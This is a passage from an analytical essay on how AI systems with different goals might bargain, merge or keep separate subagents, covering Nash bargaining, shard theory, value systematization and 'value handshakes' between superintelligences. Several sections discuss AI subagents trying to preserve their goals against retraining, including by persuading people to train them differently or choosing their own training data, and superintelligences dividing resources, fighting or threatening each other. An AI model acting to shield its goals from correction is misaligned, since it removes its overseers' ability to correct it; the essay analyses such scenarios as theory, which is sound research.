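Since every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum, there must be weights for which 500,000 clips and 250,000 staples is a best plan. The weights are 1 for clips and 2 for staples. But every split that uses all the matter satisfies

clips + 2 × staples = 1,000,000

so with these weights every such split gets the same score. As with the earlier corner solutions, the slightest change in a weight gives all the matter to one product. A weighted sum can permit the parties to share, but it can't make sharing better than giving everything to one of them. The frontier in this example is a straight line, and the same thing happens on any straight frontier.

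A natural fix is to put the scores on a common scale before adding them, for instance by giving each party one point for its best possible outcome. In this example, that again produces weights of 1 and 2, and so another tie. Treutlein shows that scaling scores by how much they vary can leave a party worse off than no deal. In his example, the first player can sacrifice 1 point to give the second player 3, but the second has nothing worth offering in return. Maximizing the scaled sum still requires the first player to do so.

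The parties can settle a tie by agreeing that A controls 500,000 units and B controls the rest, with each pursuing its own goal. Such shares are easy to confuse with weights. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) imagines a paperclip maximizer with twice the power of a staple maximizer. He adds their goals with weights of 2 and 1 and concludes that two-thirds of the resources go to paperclips. This is right if the weights are shares of matter, but an agent that maximized 2 × clips + staples would make only clips.

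A lottery can also settle the split. Nash allowed fair bargains in which chance decides who gains. If a fair coin toss decides whether A or B gets all the matter, A expects 500,000 clips and B expects 250,000 staples, the same as with the partition. But the resulting universe contains only one pattern, either a million clips or half a million staples.

Diminishing returns remove the tie by curving the frontier. If A's score is the square root of its number of clips and B's is the square root of its number of staples, even maximizing the plain sum of the scores gives a single best plan, with about 667,000 clips and 167,000 staples.

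Diminishing returns can also weaken a party's position. If A's score is the square root of its clips but B's is still linear, Nash's rule gives A a third of the matter instead of half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 38 per cent. Kıbrıs reports that under Nash's rule, a party does better as its opponent becomes more averse to risk. A party with modest, humanlike appetites would therefore tend to get a smaller share than a squiggle maximizer with the same power, though it might also need less.

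### Multiplying instead of adding

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, argues for combining scores by multiplication. The geometric average of two scores is the square root of their product, so the geometric average of 4 and 9 is 6, while their ordinary average is 6.5. When all parties have equal weight, maximizing the geometric average of their gains is the same as following Nash's rule. Unequal weights become exponents. If A has twice B's weight, the agent maximizes clips² × staples and gives A two-thirds of the matter. Changing these weights slightly moves only a little matter, but could move all of it if the agent maximized a weighted sum instead.

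Garrabrant favors multiplication partly because of scale. Adding scores requires an exchange rate between one party's points and another's, which their preferences don't supply. In his example, Cookie Monster gets so much utility from each cookie that a utilitarian would devote almost everything to feeding him. The egalitarian rule has the opposite problem with Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and takes up almost all the resources because his score hardly rises. When scores are multiplied, changing one party's units changes every option's product by the same factor, so the best option stays the same.

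Garrabrant also proves that, for some choice of units, Nash's outcome is optimal under both the sum rule and the egalitarian rule. In the example, one point could be 500,000 clips for A and 250,000 staples for B. Nash's outcome then gives each party exactly 1 point, and no split gives them more than 2 in total.

Choosing outcomes by multiplying utilities means giving up the independence axiom, one of the conditions behind expected utility. Under this axiom, if someone prefers Boston to Atlanta, adding the same chance of California to both options shouldn't reverse the preference. Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Bob prefers Boston, Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job he badly wants in California.

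With invented numbers, suppose Bob gives Atlanta 1 point, Boston 4 and California 10, while Alice gives them 3, 2 and 2, and the couple choose the option with the highest product of their scores. If California is impossible, they choose Boston, because 4 × 2 = 8 is higher than 1 × 3 = 3. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. They will move there if he gets it, and are choosing where to go if he doesn't. With Atlanta as the fallback, their expected scores are 8.2 and 2.2, which multiply to 18.04. With Boston, they are 8.8 and 2, which multiply to 17.6, so the couple now choose Atlanta. Bob already does so well in the likely case that it seems fair to let Alice have her preferred city if he doesn't get the job.

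Critics of such preferences warn that others could exploit anyone who holds them. Once the job falls through, someone might charge the couple a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they would stick to the plan they chose while California was still possible. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable. But the couple then have to carry out a plan that they would reject if they started afresh. One reader pointed out that if Bob could compensate Alice in some other way, both might be better off in Boston.

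An agent can prefer a shared outcome without giving up independence. One that maximizes ln(clips) + ln(staples) is an ordinary expected utility maximizer, and it makes 500,000 clips and 250,000 staples. But it violates Pareto indifference, because A and B, whose own scores are linear, don't mind whether they split the matter or toss a coin for all of it, while this agent much prefers the split. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a merged agent can't maximize expected utility and respect the parties' indifference between gambles while strictly preferring to share. Garrabrant's rule ranks the split and the coin toss equally, because the product of the expected scores is the same for both.

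Multiplying the parties' gains also ignores how large one party's gain is compared with the other's. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens that are worth a cent each to Alice and $10 million each to Bob. Nash's rule gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. Both would do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice part of the billion dollars. Side payments require something else that both parties value, but A and B have only the matter they are already dividing.

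Multiplying utilities also requires a zero point for each party, and the rule doesn't specify how to set it. The last column of the table shows how much this choice can matter. Garrabrant has raised this problem, and has described his ideas as a reaction to a flawed theory, not yet a complete theory themselves.

### Two parties, two patterns

In Nash's model, as Kıbrıs notes, two negotiations count as the same problem if they have the same possible scores and the same disagreement point, even if they differ physically. The other rules work the same way. None of them can select a varied outcome over a uniform one because it is varied, unless some party scores it higher for that reason.

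After a partition, A makes 500,000 copies of the clip that uses the fewest resources, and B makes 250,000 copies of the staple that uses the fewest. The fairer rules protect B's share but give B no reason to vary its staples. The earlier bound implies that two parties with one goal each need at most two patterns here.

Cooperation can even reduce the number of different patterns. Tomasik considers a staple designed so that paperclips fit inside it. Suppose the staple and clip together take 2.5 units of matter, like the earlier clip-and-staple hybrid. Under Nash's rule, the parties make about 167,000 plain clips and 333,000 hybrids. A still gets 500,000 clips, and B gets 333,000 staples instead of 250,000. Under the egalitarian rule, they make only hybrids, 400,000 of them.

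The choice of rule can matter far more for whether the universe contains anything worth having. Suppose B wants flourishing human lives instead of staples, and each life takes 2,000 units. The plain sum produces a million clips and no people. Nash's rule produces 500,000 clips and 250 lives. The egalitarian rule produces about 500 of each, with nearly all the matter going to the lives. If B cared only about the number of lives, though, they could all be copies of a single life.

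## Whether the parts of one mind would keep their bargain or merge

A bargain protects a party only as long as that party keeps some power of its own. If A and B each control half the matter, B can be sure of getting its staples, but if they hand it all to a merged agent, B has to rely on the weight that agent gives to staples. The same choice could arise within a single mind made up of subagents, parts that each have a goal and some influence over what the whole does. A novelist who also wants to see more of her children may bargain with herself over weekends. Some researchers think an AI's subagents could bargain similarly, and that the weaker ones could keep a share indefinitely. Others expect the subagents to merge into one maximizer, or one simple goal to absorb the rest.

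### Drives that depend on context

Filan (2023) introduced an interview with the researcher Quintin Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent optimizer or more of a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. Shard theory, which Pope and Alex Turner had proposed the year before, supports the second view. They hold that human values are learned influences on decisions, or "shards", each active in certain situations.

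*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then influence the person again in similar situations. Pope and Turner's other example, which the 2024 review *Shard Theory* retells, is a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around to find it, and eventually to work out where it might be.

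Udell and Noosphere89 define a shard as a computation, in a brain or an artificial network, that steers behaviour when the context activates it. A shard needn't do its own planning. Supporters of shard theory describe decisions as a kind of bidding, in which each active shard adds support to plans that include the thing it formed around. Biologists describe something similar in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate regions of its brain handle behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing predators, and a structure called the striatum gives control of the muscles to whichever region sends the strongest signal.

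On this theory, an AI would come out of training with many final goals, and its situation would determine which ones guided it. If a drive to make clips formed in factories, it might never become active in an empty galaxy. But the theory allows the shards to change. One proponent expects a wide range of such minds to end up maximizing expected utility. He considers this a mild claim, because each mind would construct its utility function to serve values it already had.

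It is also unclear whether a value could negotiate at all. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) argues that a human value isn't a single chunk of brain, a single concept or a single plan. For example, old friends who meet after many years may feel a warmth that soon fades, because the habits that made up their friendship have gone. If a value consists of habits, feelings and concepts spread throughout the mind, no single part of the mind could bargain for it. tsvibt leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate from its other machinery.

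### A coalition of goals

The parties in Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) behave more like negotiators. He treats each goal as a subagent that understands its situation and tries to preserve itself. He also assumes that the mind has a goal of making its goals more orderly, which has to bargain with the others. Outside incentives affect each subagent's bargaining position but don't dictate the result. For instance, a subagent that shared human aims might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did.

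Such a mind would have several final goals, largely determined by its early history. A goal that formed while the AI was still unsophisticated could gain some influence and keep it after cleverer subagents appeared, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. Squiggle maximizers, by contrast, would end up with goals that look much alike to humans, wherever they started. Ngo regards them as the extreme case in which the drive for order can override everything else.

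Ngo calls the idea speculative and vague. One difficulty is that a deal between goals can protect them only if the AI has some control over how its goals change. Otherwise, training could rewrite the network regardless of what its subagents agreed. He thinks AIs may eventually gain such control by selecting or creating their own training data, by choosing what to explore during training, or by persuading people to train them differently.

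### What separate goals cost

An agent whose priorities change with context can lose resources through trades it approves of. Suppose an AI values a clip at 2 points everywhere, but a staple at 3 points in the factory and 6 in the office. It has 100 staples in the factory, where a trader offers 2 clips for each. The AI accepts, since 4 points are better than 3, and now has 200 clips. In the office, the trader offers 2 staples for every 5 clips. The AI accepts again, since 12 points are better than 10, and ends up with 80 staples. It has lost a fifth of its staples and gained nothing, and after ten such rounds it would have about 11 left.

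The AI could prevent this by giving staples the same value everywhere, which would make it a more ordinary maximizer. It could also give its subagents vetoes. *Why Subagents?*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a two-member committee that changes its pizza only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee won't swap either pizza for the other. Nobody can make money by leading it through a cycle of trades. Yet no utility function over toppings describes the committee, because if it were indifferent between the two pizzas, it would be willing to swap them.

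Economists call such preferences incomplete. In "Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local", part of the book *Economics without Preferences* (2025), Mandler explains that they can arise when someone finds several utility functions reasonable and these disagree. He also denies in the book that being unable to rank options makes people irrational. Wentworth argued that a committee whose members have vetoes can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, and that such a committee often describes people and markets better than a single maximizer does.

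Markets show how history can matter in such a system. Nate Soares gives an example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, his account of a debate with Wentworth. Alice and Bob both want peppers and mushrooms, but Alice favors peppers and Bob favors mushrooms. A trader offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does. The market price is 3 peppers to a mushroom in both cases, so an outsider who knew only the prices couldn't predict whether the market would accept.

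Soares argued that vetoes still waste opportunities. Suppose someone offers two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would be 2 peppers ahead and could give one to Bob, so each would gain a pepper. Soares expects that subagents will find some way to take such an opportunity if they value resources and are smart enough to see it.

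They don't need side payments if they can agree before they know which offer will come. In another of Soares's examples, chance decides whether Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they keep their vetoes, whoever would lose the $1 refuses the offer. But each can expect to gain about $500,000 if they both promise in advance to accept whichever offer comes.

Wentworth later revised his view of subagents and accepted that they could make binding commitments of this kind, as long as the gains evened out fairly over time. The more such commitments they make, the more they behave like one agent. As in the earlier example with two regions, A and B waste opportunities unless they use the same exchange rate between clips and staples everywhere, and an agent that always uses the same rate maximizes a weighted sum of clips and staples.

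One critic objected that the committee is only a way of describing incomplete preferences. The agent may not contain anyone who gains from a deal. If it has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, it needn't regard an even chance of either as better than keeping what it has. The critic argued that such an agent can avoid predictable losses by its own standards without completing its preferences. The objection is a good one for agents that merely leave some options unranked, but it doesn't apply to a mind whose parts really compete for resources.

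Even there, the deals may be hard to arrange. Wentworth pointed out that no argument about rational trade will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to bargain over the body's energy. Soares replied that pancreases' inability to respond to such arguments is one reason they don't threaten human survival as AI does. Another participant thought intelligence would help less than Soares supposed, because parts of a mind that have little in common would have to trade through many intermediaries. He compared them to a medieval French villager trying to send $10 to a villager in China. A mind might manage one such trade if it was important enough, but thousands of different ones would interfere with each other.

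### Simpler goals that absorb older ones

A mind might also end up with fewer goals without any formal merger. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists similarly came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest moral example is utilitarianism. Someone may value honesty for its own sake at first, decide it matters only because it usually makes people better off, and then lie whenever a lie seems more useful.

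Ngo gives this as a reason to doubt that shards make AI much safer. Negotiations between shards could produce coalitions that leave some with almost no power. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might come to see all three as forms of gaining power over the world. But an AI that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might combine those values into benevolence towards other agents.

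A value that doesn't fit the new scheme may disappear. Suppose an AI has a hundred values and finds one principle that covers ninety-nine of them. Its list now has two items, the principle and the remaining value, and Ngo suggests that a pressure towards simplicity could remove the latter. If that value protected people, the AI would lose it even though nothing else in the mind opposed it.

He has also made a more general argument from compression. In his view, intelligence is partly the ability to find short descriptions that account for many observations. An agent uses the same concepts for its goals and its beliefs, and the two are not sharply distinct, since wanting something is close to believing it would be good. The pressure that simplifies beliefs should therefore simplify goals too. If it continued far enough, the agent might want only a very simple pattern, such as a squiggle.

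Ngo later weakened the first step. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers many facts about animals that she could in theory work out again, because she needs quick answers. Her knowledge becomes better organized but doesn't take up less space. Ngo now expects intelligence to arrange a mind's concepts under a few basic ones, and thinks this would still push the mind's most fundamental goals towards simplicity.

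A reader objected that a shorter description needn't mean a different goal. Suppose a simple AI wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. When it learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal in fewer words, but it still accepts the same five numbers. Ngo replied with the example of someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth. To keep this goal after learning that the Earth is round, they would have to imagine a world in which the photographs from space were fake and much of physics was wrong. It is simpler to replace the goal with a related one, such as going into space or to one of the poles.

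Both examples seem right, but they involve different kinds of goals. An agent has to revise a goal that depends on a false belief, but it can keep a goal that doesn't and find a better way to express it. Many goals fall in between. "Air" turned out to be a mixture of gases, so an agent that cares about air has to decide which other mixtures count. It could settle each case separately, or it could start caring about gases in general, which is simpler but changes what the agent will accept.

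Another reader asked why an agent that valued three things would replace them with a fourth, even one that summarized them well. The agent could use the summary for quick decisions and occasionally check it against the original values. Ngo replied that the original values often don't determine what to do, especially when two of them conflict, so a capable mind would want a principle that settles such cases. But people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, and they rarely feel the need for a theory of which foods they like.

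Ngo gives reasons to doubt that the process would end in squiggles. An AI also tends to preserve its existing values, which he calls conservatism, and a squiggle goal would be alien to its earlier versions. Large artificial networks have more room than human brains, so they may need less simplification to be equally capable. A superintelligence would also still use concepts at many scales. "Maximize intelligence" might be almost as simple for it as a molecular pattern, and "maximize human flourishing" might not be far behind. Systematization may well reduce the number of goals, but there is much less reason to think that the remaining goals would be worthless.

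### The cake and the need for honest reports

Ngo uses a cake to explain why subagents might refuse to merge. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. They consider building an agent that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. As with clips and staples, unequal weights would give everything to one of them, and equal weights would make every split equally good, so a tiny incentive could decide it. They might toss a coin instead, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out.

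One reader replied that Alice and Bob should welcome such an agent if they don't yet know whose cakes will be cheaper to make. The agent could give all the cake to whichever of them was cheaper to supply. Suppose they have $120, and one person's cakes will cost $1 each and the other's $1.50, with even odds on whose will be cheaper. If they split the money equally, the cheaper person gets 60 cakes and the other gets 40, so each expects 50. If the agent spends everything on the cheaper person, that person gets 120 cakes and the other gets none, so each expects 60. Someone who valued every cake equally would take the gamble and accept the even chance of getting nothing.

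Ngo agreed, but thought the deal would fail under less ideal conditions. Each party has a reason to mislead the other about costs while they negotiate, and whichever one learns that no cake is coming has a reason to leave. Outsiders can also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice's might offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and the merged agent would then spend Bob's money on Alice. Bob could prevent this only if he had kept enough power to stop the agent, in which case the merger wouldn't be complete.

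For these reasons Ngo expects subagents that can't verify each other's honesty to agree on a procedure that each does best by following. A familiar example is one person cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece. Suppose A and B divide two regions, each with a million units of matter. As in the earlier example, a clip takes 1 unit in the first region and 2 in the second, while a staple takes 2 in the first and 1 in the second. A doesn't know B's costs, so it makes two heaps that would each yield 750,000 clips. One contains three-quarters of the first region, and the other contains everything else. B chooses the second heap and makes 1,125,000 staples. Neither has to tell the other anything, and no other division would give one of them more without giving the other less. B benefits more, but A still gets as many clips as it would from half of each region.

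Some problems have no procedure this neat. Ngo lists other possibilities, including letting each subagent control one type of decision, choosing a subagent at random, or holding a vote. Unlike a fixed list of outcomes, a procedure still works in situations nobody foresaw. But with a procedure, the mind as a whole may no longer have anything that deserves to be called a goal.

A coalition that consults everyone can also become slow and ineffective. Ngo compares this to how large organizations decay when their departments lose clear responsibilities. The mind could reorganize itself from time to time, but its subagents would have to trust whoever did the reorganizing. A competitor with a single goal would have neither problem.

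### Promises to an earlier self

Early deals can preserve a weak subagent's influence only if later, more capable subagents keep them. An AI that has become much smarter may decide that an old promise was a mistake and that keeping it now means giving up a lot. The subagents that made the deal were probably too unsophisticated to predict reliably whether anyone would keep it, so they couldn't have made their cooperation depend on such a prediction.

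Ngo thinks a concern for the future might make up for this. If an AI breaks the promises of its past self, it has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so it might make a general practice of staying loyal to its earlier selves. He adds that growth makes old promises easier to keep, just as an adult can easily buy what he wanted as a child. He hopes AIs will treat humans the same way, but warns against wishful thinking.

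As an AI grows, a promise of a fixed amount is much easier to keep than a promise of a fixed share. Suppose a young AI with 10,000 units of matter promises 1,000 to the subagent that wants staples. When the AI has a million units, keeping that promise takes only a thousandth of them. If it had promised a tenth of everything it would ever own, it would now owe 100,000. But the fixed amount leaves the subagent with a negligible share of the future. That might be enough for a goal like keeping people alive on one planet, but a subagent that wanted as many staples as possible would insist on the tenth.

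Distance might also keep a mind divided. Signals between neighbouring stars take years, so a superintelligence that spread through a galaxy couldn't consult all its parts before each decision. Some parts might start to act for themselves. But if they all began as copies with the same goal, distance alone would not lead them to build different things.

### What a lasting coalition would build

Vetoes would tend to preserve whatever already existed when the coalition formed. If a thousand subagents each wanted to protect a different kind of thing, each could block a plan that destroyed the kind it cared about, however much the plan produced of the others. If one subagent cared about the people then alive, the AI might have to leave them alone. A merged agent that added up linear scores would not be constrained in this way, because enough clips would make up for any loss.

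But a veto protects only what the subagent holding it values. One reader of *Why Subagents?* hoped that a single subagent could veto every plan that stopped people from switching the AI off. Wentworth answered that this subagent would itself be a utility maximizer, so someone would still have to specify the right goal for it. A subagent might also trade its veto away. One that cared only about the number of staples would let the coalition melt down a historic staple in exchange for two new ones.

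Goals that depend on context could also preserve some variety. The AI that gives staples 3 points in the factory and 6 in the office makes only clips in the factory, where clips earn 2 points per unit of matter and staples earn 1.5. In the office, staples earn 3 points per unit, so it makes only staples. If it protected itself from the trader by giving staples the average value of 4.5 everywhere, they would earn 2.25 points per unit and it would stop making clips. A third place would add a third product only if the AI had some other goal there.

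Guaranteed shares would ensure that every subagent's product gets made. If a thousand subagents each controlled 1,000 units of matter and each wanted a different object, they would make a thousand kinds of object, where a merged agent with linear scores might make only one. Each subagent would still fill its share with copies of the design of its object that uses the fewest resources. Ngo's later work allows for subagents that are coalitions of smaller ones, which could divide their shares further. The division would stop at subagents that wanted only to increase some count, and these would fill their shares with identical copies.

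Voting could lead to guaranteed shares even if the rules didn't provide for them. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose a hundred subagents have one vote each, and one of them wants people to flourish, which would take a thousandth of the AI's matter. Without a deal, people have a 1 per cent chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. The other ninety-nine subagents could offer that one a guaranteed thousandth in exchange for its vote. Both sides would gain, because people would be certain to get what they needed, and the others would have 99.9 per cent of the matter for certain instead of a 99 per cent chance of all of it. However, Ngo notes that such bargaining also rewards subagents that start from extreme positions to win concessions. A subagent that threatened to use its vote for something the others hated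 might get far more than a thousandth.

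## Value handshakes between superintelligences

A value handshake is a deal in which AIs with different goals avoid fighting, either by dividing resources or by merging into one agent that serves all their goals. Separate AIs would have their own territory and weapons, so each could fight if talks failed.

### Where the idea came from

Wei Dai (2008) described the idea before it was called a value handshake. His mailing-list message, *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each side keeps secrets. They can also merge, but managers and staff don't always do what the owners want. Dai thought AIs could merge without that drawback by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, checking it during construction,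 and handing everything over to it. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a single agent.

The blogger Scott Alexander used the phrase "values handshake" in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story he reposted in 2017, about five years after writing it. In the story, a newly built AI reasons that an older and stronger one probably exists, and negotiates with a simulation of it. They discuss how AIs that don't know which of them is stronger could agree that the winner will protect the loser's values. Some would adopt the average of their two value systems, while others would leave the weaker AI alone in its own star system.

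The best-known version is in Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, published on 1 April 2018. The essay combines the handshake with four other ideas in a half-joking argument for the existence of God. In its example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. If they fought, either might be wiped out. Both would have to turn matter into weapons, the winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might wreck everything as it lost. If the AIs trust each other, they can instead replace themselves with a successor that combines their values in proportion to their strength. If the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the successor aims for paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix".

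### What each side could get by fighting

Suppose the AIs are contesting a million units of matter and a war would destroy 10 per cent of it. A, which wants paperclips, has a 60 per cent chance of winning the remaining 900,000 units, so it expects 540,000 from war. B, which wants thumbtacks, expects 360,000. If each AI values every extra unit equally, both prefer any split that gives A between 54 and 64 per cent of the matter to war. This range is 10 percentage points wide because war would destroy 10 per cent of the matter. Nash's bargaining rule, with war as the outcome if they fail to agree, divides the 100,000 units that peace would save equally and gives A 59 per cent of the total.

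Tomasik thinks compromises in general have to match each side's odds of victory, which depend on its resources and potential to grow. He accepts that this amounts to "might makes right", but sees no way to avoid it. Two evenly matched bull seals could likewise divide a harem of 100 cows equally and avoid injury. He suggests that animals may fight anyway because the odds are hard to estimate.

The range also depends on how each AI's score grows with its share of matter. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain four times as much if it is twice the size. Such an agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter to a guaranteed half. The table shows which splits each side would accept, given the same odds and the same losses from war.

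| Score for a share of the matter | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 32% | 86% |
| Linear | 54% | 64% |
| Square | 70% | 43% |

In the last row, no split satisfies both AIs. They could still avoid war and the destruction it causes by drawing lots at 60–40 odds, with the winner taking everything.

Alexander adds that superintelligences might be able to predict who would win, which would make fighting pointless. But if both were certain that A would win, A would have no reason to accept a 60–40 split, because it could get 900,000 units by fighting. It would offer B at most the 100,000 that war would destroy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, compares such deals to insurance in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning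 strikes, but not afterwards. The side that is going to lose therefore does better by making a deal while the outcome is still uncertain.

### Dividing territory or building a successor

Alexander thought merging would be better than a territorial treaty, partly because some resources may suit one product more than the other. In the earlier example of two regions that each suit a different product, with thumbtacks in place of staples, a merged agent makes a million clips and a million thumbtacks. If A instead controls 60 per cent of each region and B controls the rest, the two make only 900,000 clips and 600,000 thumbtacks. A and B could match the merged agent's output by swapping territory, but a merged agent wouldn't have to negotiate each swap.

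A successor that maximized 0.6 × clips + 0.4 × thumbtacks would also make a million of each, even though the weights are 60–40. If each product took 1 unit of matter everywhere, the same successor would make only clips, because each unit would add 0.6 points as a clip but only 0.4 as a thumbtack. B would then get nothing, so it would have done better to fight.

The deal therefore has to specify more than weights. It could fix how much matter goes to each product, guarantee B a minimum number of thumbtacks, or have the successor maximize clips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4. The last option puts 60 per cent of the matter into clips when both products take the same amount of matter everywhere, and it still produces a million of each in the two-region case. Adjusting the weights in the sum wouldn't work as well, because on a straight frontier weights can at best make every split score the same.

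*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a harder case. One AI scores 1 point if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and otherwise 0. The other has the same goal for staples. If they split the universe evenly, both would score 0. A successor that added their scores would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a fair coin toss, but an agent that maximizes expected utility can't prefer a toss between two outcomes to each of them. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into one that was irrational by the usual standard. They could avoid this by tossing the coin first and then building a successor with only the winner's goal.

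### When the parties make different predictions

Dai also imagines two AIs that find a locked safe. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Each AI values the contents at 3 points, and trying a combination costs money that could otherwise earn that AI 2 points. On its own, each would expect 2.7 points from trying its combination. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 points from trying either, and leave the safe shut. The two AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

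Critch and Russell avoid this problem by keeping the parties' beliefs separate. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets 30 points from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. As with the earlier bet on a star's planets, both would rather give the whole cake to whoever is right than split it, because each then expects 27 points instead of 20. No robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their points can give both of them an expected 27.

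Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must choose actions that maximize

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Each w is a party's starting weight. Each P is the probability the party's original beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed, and each E is the score the party expects from the action, based on its own beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. If we leave out the equal weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so the robot gives it all to Alice.

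The shift can build up over time. Suppose A and B start with weights of 60 and 40, and their successor makes ten observations. B had given each one a 60 per cent chance and A 50 per cent. Each observation multiplies B's weight by 0.6 and A's by 0.5, so B overtakes A after the third, and by the tenth A has about 20 per cent of the total weight. If the scores are linear and both products take the same matter, the successor switches from clips to thumbtacks after the third observation.

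*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* notes that the arithmetic resembles Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. Here the evidence changes whose goals get priority. A party that predicts well wins a bet that both sides accepted because each expected to win. Winning doesn't make its goals better, and the loser may later want to back out.

The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has finished revising its own in response. If the parties had the same beliefs, the weights would never change. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents will mostly settle their disagreements about facts, in which case shifting weights would matter little for superintelligences.

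### Secrets and promises

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning the war is 70 per cent, while B thinks its own is 50 per cent. If war would destroy a tenth of the matter, A will demand at least 63 per cent of the matter and B at least 45 per cent, which together exceed 100 per cent. A settlement is possible only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than about 111 per cent.

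The superintelligences could compare evidence of their strength, but each has an incentive to exaggerate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that because this problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of ability, more capable AIs may not overcome it by default. Sharing real evidence can also be dangerous. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in markets for information, where buyers want to inspect information before they pay, but once they have inspected it, they already have it. Similarly, an AI that revealed its weapons to prove its strength would help its rival defend against them.

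Even AIs with no secrets might be unable to trust each other's promises. One could accept a division of resources today and attack after growing stronger. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that agents in this position often need a commitment device, which restricts what they can do or penalizes them for breaking their word.

A jointly built successor is one such device. Dai thought it would be much easier for both sides to verify a new AI as they built it than for either to prove what code it was already running. They could also transfer their resources in small steps, so that neither gave up everything before the other. AIs that couldn't merge might each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check the results, though Dai pointed out that there would be no third party once only two groups were left.

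Distance makes it harder to check whether each party is keeping the agreement. Tomasik estimates that one round of talks across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would take about 110 million years. Any party that had broken the agreement in its galaxy could destroy inspectors when they arrived. He suggests placing every party in every galaxy so that they can keep each other in check locally, or agreeing on a division before they spread. AIs from different civilizations that meet only after spreading couldn't use the second option, and either option could fail if the AIs' goals drifted over billions of years.

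### Threats

A party can also gain a larger share by threatening destruction. In the discussion of *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, one reader compared three kinds of warfare. Suppose the weaker AI has 20 per cent of the matter, the stronger has 80, and they follow Nash's rule. If the weaker AI can ruin all its own territory and 99 per cent of its rival's, neither would keep much without a deal, so they split the matter almost equally. If it can ruin only its own territory, its rival would still keep 80 per cent without a deal, so the weaker AI gets 10. If its rival can capture its territory before it ruins anything, it gets nothing.

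Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, treats threats as a major danger in deals between people or AIs with different values. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. The technology that makes contracts reliable could make the problem worse, because Alice could also use it to commit to carrying out her threat.

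Some goals are much easier to exploit with threats than others. For an AI that only values thumbtacks, the worst outcome is a universe with none, but anyone who cares about people can face outcomes far worse than an empty universe and might give up everything to prevent them. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves. If someone carried out a threat, part of the universe might contain suffering, which is worse than squiggles.

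### Competition before a deal

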